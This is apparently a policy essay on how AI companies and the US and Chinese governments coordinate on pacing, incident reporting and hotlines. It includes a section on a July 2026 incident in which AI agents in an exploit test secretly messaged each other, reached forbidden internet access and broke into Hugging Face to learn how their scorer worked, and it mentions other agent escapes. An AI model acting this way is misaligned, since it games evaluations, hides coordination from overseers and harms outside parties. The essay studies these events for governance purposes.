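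Companies also have reasons to avoid such a registry. Vague plans leave them room to bargain with regulators and change their minds, and a badly chosen trigger could make them stop work over a false alarm. Mengesha accepts that the benefits would be spread widely while each company bore its own costs, so governments would have to reward good plans, for instance with access to public computing power.

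### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also covers the preceding months and OpenAI's response.

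The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them discovered they could leave each other messages in a service meant for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Many could already work out the flag by other means, but they thought the test's scorer would check how they had obtained it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The version OpenAI was using had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

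| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the software service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Agents taking ExploitGym create a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
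| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

#### What was already in place

Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", according to the broadcaster KQED. Two days after the first agent left its message, Raunak and Cihon of the US standards agency NIST were still "sketching the problem space" for the government's response to AI incidents, in a presentation from 14 May (*AI Incident Management*, 2026).

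OpenAI had an incident response plan, but the warning signs from May didn't reach the leaders who dealt with the July outage, or at least not in a form that showed their significance. It also had systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

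California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The legal institute LawAI thought it far from clear whether the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois applied. The EU's rules did apply, and OpenAI notified the European authorities, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, warn that future incidents may fall outside them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

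These rules covered what a developer must tell a regulator and did little to help companies respond together. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. Under a shared protocol, the announcement might have prompted every developer running similar tests to check its agents.

#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused part of its training for models intended for release and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the activity. This is the kind of precommitment Mengesha recommends, though only within one company.

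Other companies became more open. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article also reports that OpenAI changed its mind about SB 53. METR asked companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide agreement, and that Amodei made the attack the main example in his essay on pacing.

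The federal government responded in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website during testing. A White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three agencies published voluntary guidance (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. The Hugging Face attack in July would almost certainly count, so American developers now have a clearer shared term for it.

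Much as with WannaCry, the crisis quickly led to reforms in the company and the country concerned, but not to a binding international agreement. This is unsurprising by Chatham House's criteria, because the attack killed nobody and was plainly one American company's failure, so China had little reason to feel equally at risk.

### Doubts about waiting for a crisis

People may prepare for the wrong crisis. California passed SB 53 less than a year before the attack, but the law didn't cover it. The October guidance fits July's events much better because it was written afterwards, but the next crisis may be different. Mengesha therefore proposes testing plans against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast, and Chatham House proposes writing treaties in modules for the same reason. The simplest preparations depend least on prediction. For example, Washington and Moscow set up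 their hotline with nuclear war in mind, but first relied on it in 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours.

A more serious worry is that relying on a crisis excuses delay. If every government believes agreement is impossible before a disaster, none will expect the others to move sooner, and waiting becomes the focal point. The first crisis could also be too severe to recover from. One of METR's investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning "might be the last one we get". Chatham House calls its own approach second-best, and Mengesha still considers prevention the best investment against existential risk. Preparing a treaty or crisis plan also doesn't require anyone to wait for a crisis to use it. But governments may treat a finished draft as an achievement and feel less pressure to sign it.

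Evidence of danger may also fail to persuade. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that industry critics blamed many of the recent incidents on companies' poor security. People who accept that explanation will want better sandboxes, while people who blame the agents' own behaviour may want slower development. A defence ministry could read the same reports and conclude that it needs such agents before its rival has them.

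Independent investigation can narrow such disagreements, but it depends on access. OpenAI let METR read more than a thousand unedited transcripts but could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledged that its drafting and editing were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions. An investigation across the Pacific would need far more trust.

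Rivals can agree on some measures after a crisis without agreeing on everything it means. Kennedy and Khrushchev drew different lessons from the Cuban missile crisis, but both wanted a faster way to send messages. American and Chinese officials could likewise disagree about why an AI system failed but still both want warning of the next failure before it reaches their networks. An agreement to slow development would require much more, because each side would have to fear the technology more than falling behind and believe that the other did too.

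## Coordination among rival AI companies and their government

American AI companies should find it easier to cooperate than rival governments do. They share a legal system, their researchers know each other, and one government has authority over all of them. In the second half of 2026, several of their leaders came to agree that AI development should slow down, but they bound themselves to much less.

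| Date in 2026 | Step | What it committed companies to |
|---|---|---|
| June | President Trump signs an order on government access to models before release | Nothing, because access is voluntary |
| By 2 September | OpenAI and then Anthropic pause some training | Nothing further, because each acted alone |
| September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators |
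| September | Altman and Musk agree that AI should slow down | Nothing specific |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Four layers of controls, without legal force |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay | Anthropic delays a training run and tries a 14-day wait |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement on cryptography | Both plan to change their encryption by mid-2027 |

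### Amodei's three steps

In a June essay, Amodei wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He said these were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model helped convince him that the risks were now undeniable.

By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. An Anthropic researcher then resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity, and Amodei published his plan within days.

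In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying models to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers much more, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

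His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

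Only the first step was binding, and it applied only to Anthropic, which promised to admit evaluators whether or not its rivals did and called on governments to require them to do the same.

Altman and Musk soon agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). But people who want a slowdown may have very different speeds in mind, and their agreement gave rivals no particular limit to expect. Their companies also had strong reasons to keep going. Later that month, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, although Altman had postponed its stock market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

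### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave the companies a common text. The signatories on 29 September were President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

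1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including its cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

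The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance or specifies a capability at which it must stop. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals might not learn what they find. The signatories also did little that was new. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices and that existing safeguards sometimes fail.

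The June executive order, also voluntary, provides for developers to give the government access to frontier models before release. Officials can learn about a model through this early access, and directors learn about their own company through the accord's four layers, but developers can't learn from either arrangement whether a competitor is holding back.

The accord probably did more to make self-policing a focal point than to establish a safety standard. Its signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which lets each company decide what is safe enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and Amodei calling the accord only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, took the accord as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility.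 On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI agents more persistent and independent.

Signing was also a weak signal of intent. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, people contributed more after voting to penalise those who didn't contribute. The accord has no penalty, so a company that planned to ignore it could still have signed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Huang and Amodei had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Both could sign because the accord did not require them to settle either dispute.

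The accord's text could still become more useful, because its four layers are easy to remember and a signatory without an outside auditor would now be visibly departing from what it signed. Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord but did not join November's Paris Declaration, so the White House may be able to bring together companies that an international declaration cannot.

### Antitrust law

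The accord's regular meetings let rivals reach further agreements, but some of these could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among competitors to improve their products more slowly is an obvious target for an antitrust challenge. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause.

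Amodei's September essay raised the same problem. He thought that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

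On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Their complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They want an injunction and triple damages, but don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

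The suit reveals a difficulty for any company trying to create a focal point, though it doesn't show that a court would accept the plaintiff's argument. Rivals are more likely to expect restraint if a company announces it publicly and others respond publicly, but these statements can also help a plaintiff argue that there was an agreement.

Agreements between AI companies on release dates, training speeds or computing power carry more antitrust risk than sharing incident reports or testing methods, because they directly restrict competition over what companies build and when they release it. A safety motive may not protect such agreements. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

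A focal point may be legally safer than a negotiated pause, because a violation of section 1 requires an agreement. If one company adopted a waiting period and others independently decided to do the same, they might not have broken the law. But that defence weakens the more openly each company invites the others to follow.

The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this wouldn't stop consumers from suing. Congress could give stronger protection by exempting specified safety discussions from antitrust law. It could also impose the same limit on every developer, so they wouldn't need to agree on one. The accord does neither. The plaintiffs' objection that no agency had compelled the companies to slow down would also apply to a voluntary accord.

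A law could also reach companies that did not sign the accord. The accord covers no Chinese developers, and the American companies Microsoft and Thinking Machines have not signed it. New companies could join the race later. If a company outside an agreement began to catch up, the signatories would have to decide whether to keep waiting, as governments would if a rival ignored a treaty. An American law would solve only the domestic part of this problem.

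### How evaluators could make promises checkable

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts using that model to build the next one. Evaluators embedded in the company could see both. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

The assurance game shows why this could matter even if evaluators miss some violations. As before, suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each company, a joint race is worth 2, and holding back alone is worth 0. If evaluators catch a company racing while its rival still has time to respond, the rival races too and both get 2. The next table gives the belief threshold for two possible payoffs from racing alone undetected.

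| Chance of catching a racer in time | Threshold if racing alone is worth 3 | Threshold if racing alone is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | None |
| 25% | 55% | None |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |

In the last column, the companies start in a prisoner's dilemma. Once evaluators have more than a one-in-three chance of catching a racer in time, the game becomes an assurance game, and a focal point can help the companies coordinate. In the middle column, the game is already an assurance game, but better detection lowers the confidence each company needs.

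These figures depend on the rival learning of the violation soon enough to catch up completely. Evaluators who discovered a secret training run after six months would be much less useful. They would also need to be free to report what they found. Amodei's plan has them report incidents, whereas the accord requires an outside auditor to report to the board.

Evaluators' independence is another problem, as METR acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI. Evaluators who need a company's permission have a reason to avoid offending it. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. For now, each company decides whether to grant access, though Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

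### The testing agreement that failed

Rivals could also check each other. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. In 2026 they nearly made a formal agreement to test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* gives the terms, as reported by The Information, of an agreement OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing to stress-test each other's models. Under the agreement, which would have been legally binding, each company would have tested the other's commercially available models for flaws and dangers through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model. Unreleased models were excluded, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

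Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests three obstacles. A tester might learn trade secrets or distil the other company's model, and a documented warning from a rival could expose a developer to lawsuits if it released the model anyway.

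The terms make the first two explanations less convincing. A customer who pays for API access can already probe a released model and collect its answers, and the companies had promised not to keep each other's data. The risk of lawsuits fits better, because even a test of a public model could produce a written warning. Musk, who suggested a similar idea at the All-In Summit, said liability would be "enormous" if a company ignored a rival's warning. But he offered this as a reason testing would work, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the risk of lawsuits ended the talks.

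Liability can discourage a company from inviting outside tests, but it can also encourage the company to act on the results once the tests are done. A law requiring every developer to accept outside tests would remove the first effect, because no company could avoid a warning by refusing the tests.

Even a signed agreement would have had a large gap, because tests limited to released models would not have covered the training run in which the first warning sign before the Hugging Face attack appeared. Mutual testing could have helped the companies compare safeguards, but it could not have verified a slowdown.

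### One company slows down

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes legislation that would not depend on companies trusting each other. It rests on five principles, some of which Lifland quotes in detail:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
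- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.
- Pacing would tie further advances in capability to improvements in safety and security.

The government could block a release, a training run or internal use of a model if the risk to the public were unacceptable. The process would need clear rules to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes, because the science of assessing AI risks is still too weak to settle every case.

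For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A waiting period has a clearer starting point than a limit on "dangerous" capabilities, but 14, 60 and 90 days are all possible focal points. Whichever one companies chose, rivals could not check that a company had waited without access to it.

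Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the main reasons were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this figure was slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still improve its methods and existing models. Both assessments could be right, since the delay could cost Anthropic its competitive position while hardly changing when somebody first builds a dangerous system.

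Waiting periods have a larger effect in the project's model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
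|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

These estimates assume that the waiting periods continue as AI takes over more of the research. Even then, researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly less capable. The figures all come from one model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. But they suggest the current proposals would fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

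Amodei hopes that Anthropic's example will spread without a formal agreement, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a lawful way to make one option stand out, but Amodei offers no figures for how often it works. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits may name a practice just to show that they fit in. He also objects that a company trying to lead on safety by staying at the frontier gives its rivals another reason to race.

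### Acting together on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI found it easier to cooperate on a security problem. On 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) calls the announcement a "rare joint statement".

Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, according to the text Anthropic published (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had planned to adopt those standards several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods,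 and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

Several things made this cooperation easier than a slowdown. The US standards agency NIST had already published the post-quantum standards, so the companies did not have to argue about a replacement. Each company would benefit from protecting its own systems even if the other did nothing. Withholding the methods gave neither company an obvious advantage, since both had found weaknesses. They could also work with a government that wanted the same result.

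Security pressure helped the companies cooperate in this case because they all feared what attackers might do, but it also limited who could take part. The companies gave their findings to the American government and noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". A foreign government has to accept their account of the danger without seeing the methods. The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is about research that gives defenders time to act, but opponents of pacing could apply it to AI development in general.

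### Who gains from pacing?

Critics suspect that calls for restraint serve the companies making them. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford the staff to follow complicated rules but a ten-person start-up cannot. If the rules also restricted open-source models, customers might have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. Ehsan raises a similar concern that two dominant companies testing and certifying each other could make it harder for others to enter the market.

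Amodei's proposals avoid part of this problem because they apply to frontier developers, and a ten-person start-up is unlikely to be one. But a broad definition of "frontier developer" could cover smaller companies, and even a narrow one could discourage new competitors at the frontier.

Some of his other proposals are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability just because they followed federal rules. A company seeking only to protect its position would probably want the opposite on both points. Anthropic may also lose part of its lead by delaying training, although restraint can bring commercial benefits. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the second essay. That rise doesn't show why Anthropic slowed down, but it makes it harder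 for rivals to see the delay as a sacrifice.

The other main criticism is that pacing would help China. Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports continued controls on chip exports and three further bills, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He also seeks cooperation with Beijing on safety.

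This reply works for a short delay, such as six weeks, but is weaker for the much longer slowdown Lifland wants. Chip controls might extend the American lead, but they could also make Chinese officials less willing to believe that American proposals for restraint are meant to protect both countries.

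## Coordination between the United States and China

A law that slowed every American developer would not bind Chinese ones, so a wider slowdown would need some understanding between the two governments. They held official talks on AI in 2026. By early December, they had publicly agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but they had not agreed to limit development.

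### From Beijing to Shenzhen

| Date in 2026 | Event | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | President Trump visits Beijing | AI becomes a subject for regular talks |
| September | Trade negotiators meet in the United States | They hold a first dialogue on AI |
| 23–25 September | President Xi visits Washington | Agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Support for undefined "minimum guardrails" |
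| Mid-December | G20 summit in Miami | Still to come |

Experts disagreed about how much the May visit had achieved. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited it with bringing AI into a more practical framework for talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was less certain about what the new channels would deliver.

The September dialogue took place within a trade negotiation led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. Officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), the two sides agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and hoped to reach consensus on major risks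 such as runaway AI agents. Attaching AI to trade got the talks started, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

Trump expected little from the Washington summit. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet at the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

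Each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House list, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with an exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents". The differences are small, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but each government could later hold the other to the wording in its own list.

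It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November, Bessent said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover a direct alert channel and the sharing of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, a caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November. No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by 5 December. Officials may have met without announcing it, or discussed AI during the leaders' summit instead.

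After the summit, held alongside the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

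Bessent's wording leaves it unclear which military decisions the understanding covers. In one sentence quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". An AI system that picked a target for one drone might break the broader rule but not the narrower one. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding does go further than the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

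### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and break into the servers of a Chinese hospital. The company notices before the hospital does. For a warning to reach Beijing in time to help, several things have to happen:

1. The company recognises the escape as an incident and tells an American agency.
2. The agency decides that the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
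3. An American duty officer contacts a Chinese counterpart who has the authority to act.
4. The message explains when the break-in began, which systems the agents reached, how to recognise them and whether they are still active.
5. Chinese technicians check the hospital's network, and their government decides whether to treat the event as an accident or an attack.

If the message listed the internet addresses and stolen passwords that the agents had used, the Chinese technicians could check for both in the hospital's records. But they could not tell from those records whether the agents had acted on their own or an American intelligence service had sent them. A useful warning therefore contains as many facts as possible that the receiver can check independently. It doesn't need to include the model's weights or explain how the company trained the model.

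The governments have publicly settled very little of this procedure.

| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes, both governments have announced one |
| What counts as an incident? | No shared definition |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Neither side has named an office |
| How quickly must a warning arrive? | Bessent expects it to be swift, but there is no deadline |
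| What must the sender disclose? | No agreed list |
| What happens if a government stays silent? | No agreed consequence |

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, shows that people on the Chinese side were aware of these gaps. It says negotiators had run short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November. It proposes agreeing first on which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Officials could then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what to share and what to do if someone failed to report.

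In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Those incidents were easier to define than AI incidents because both countries knew what a nuclear explosion was. If an AI agent copies itself to a rented server, that could be a harmless fault, an escape or the start of an attack.

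Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have exchanged warnings through permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which are staffed day and night and use standard message formats. Routine notices about missile tests kept the staff in practice. An AI channel used only for emergencies would not give its staff this practice, and it might go untested until the first real emergency.

The right recipient may not be obvious either. If the hospital's technicians suspected an attack, China's military would probably want to know before its trade officials did. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the published lists contain no explanation of how it would connect to the AI channel.

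### Why warnings were easier to agree on than limits

A promise to send warnings requires neither country to change its chips, models or training plans, so it was compatible with Trump's wish to leave AI as it was. Like the 1963 hotline, it also requires little trust.

The sender of a warning can benefit from it as well as the receiver. Suppose that being mistaken for an attacker would do a government 10 units of harm, and that the other side would make this mistake 40% of the time if it discovered an intrusion unaided but only 10% of the time after a warning. The expected harm from warning is then 1 from being misunderstood plus perhaps 0.5 from embarrassment and lost secrets, or 1.5 in total. The expected harm from silence is 4 multiplied by the chance of discovery, so warning is better if that chance is above 1.5/4, or about 38%.

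These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that governments will be most willing to report incidents the other side would have discovered anyway, and least willing to report an escape that a laboratory contained. Such a near miss might reveal more about what future models could do. To learn about near misses, the governments would need a separate exchange, perhaps with delayed reports that omit company names.

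Incident reports could still become the basis for a larger agreement. 玉渊谭天 argues that without notification there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Officials who had classified 20 incidents together would also have a shared vocabulary for writing a rule. This would follow, on a small scale, Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into steps.

However, notification does not automatically lead to restraint. The Soviet nuclear stockpile kept growing for about 15 years after the 1971 agreement. A government can report every accident and still race, and its reports would not reveal a secret training run that went well.

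### Which fears the two governments share

| Fear | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems escape control | Talks should cover runaway agents | Governments need early notice of escapes |
| AI starts a military action | A human must take part in major operations | AI should stay under human control |
| The rival misuses AI | "Dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks | Washington wants to tighten its controls on Chinese AI |
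| The rival gains the advantage | American laboratories must keep their lead | Global rules should be fair and equitable, with the UN as the main channel |

The two governments' fears overlap in the first two rows. Neither government gains if its own AI agents escape or a machine starts a war without orders, and each would want to know if this had happened to the other. The fears in the last two rows divide the governments. Bessent argued that keeping the American lead was the best defence against Chinese models, but China would see that lead as a threat.

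The United States and China prefer different forums for similar reasons. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. China has more potential supporters at the UN than in bilateral talks. Trump, by contrast, has rejected global regulation of AI.

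Cyberattacks are the hardest case because both governments fear accidents, but each also fears a deliberate attack by the other. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company, the break-in might be an accident or an operation that the Chinese government had ordered. A notification system helps only if the victim thinks this difference matters and believes what the sender says about it.

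"Human control" is the closest thing the two governments have to a common phrase. Xi used it in September, and Bessent expressed a similar idea about military AI in his account of the Shenzhen meeting. The phrase could become a focal point for refusing to let machines start a major attack. Like the Biden-Xi statement, it would not limit AI development.

### Would anyone answer?

Past crises give reason to doubt that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would work. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan. American officials tried for hours to call their Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues when the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for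 a call, and China's defence ministry declined.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* summarises a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche points out that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. One could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even with a communication channel in place.

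In 2001 and 2023, the country receiving the call was angry or embarrassed and had little to gain by answering. A warning about escaped agents is different, because the receiver needs the information to protect itself. China would have a strong reason to answer a call from an American official warning that a hospital was under attack, but less reason to answer a call asking whether a Chinese laboratory was behind an attack on an American one. The channel is therefore likely to work better for warnings than for accusations, and the greater danger with warnings is that nobody makes the call.

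Regular contact might help with both. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, discusses the incident line as part of a regular habit of talking. Monthly test messages would at least show which office had stopped answering before an emergency occurred.

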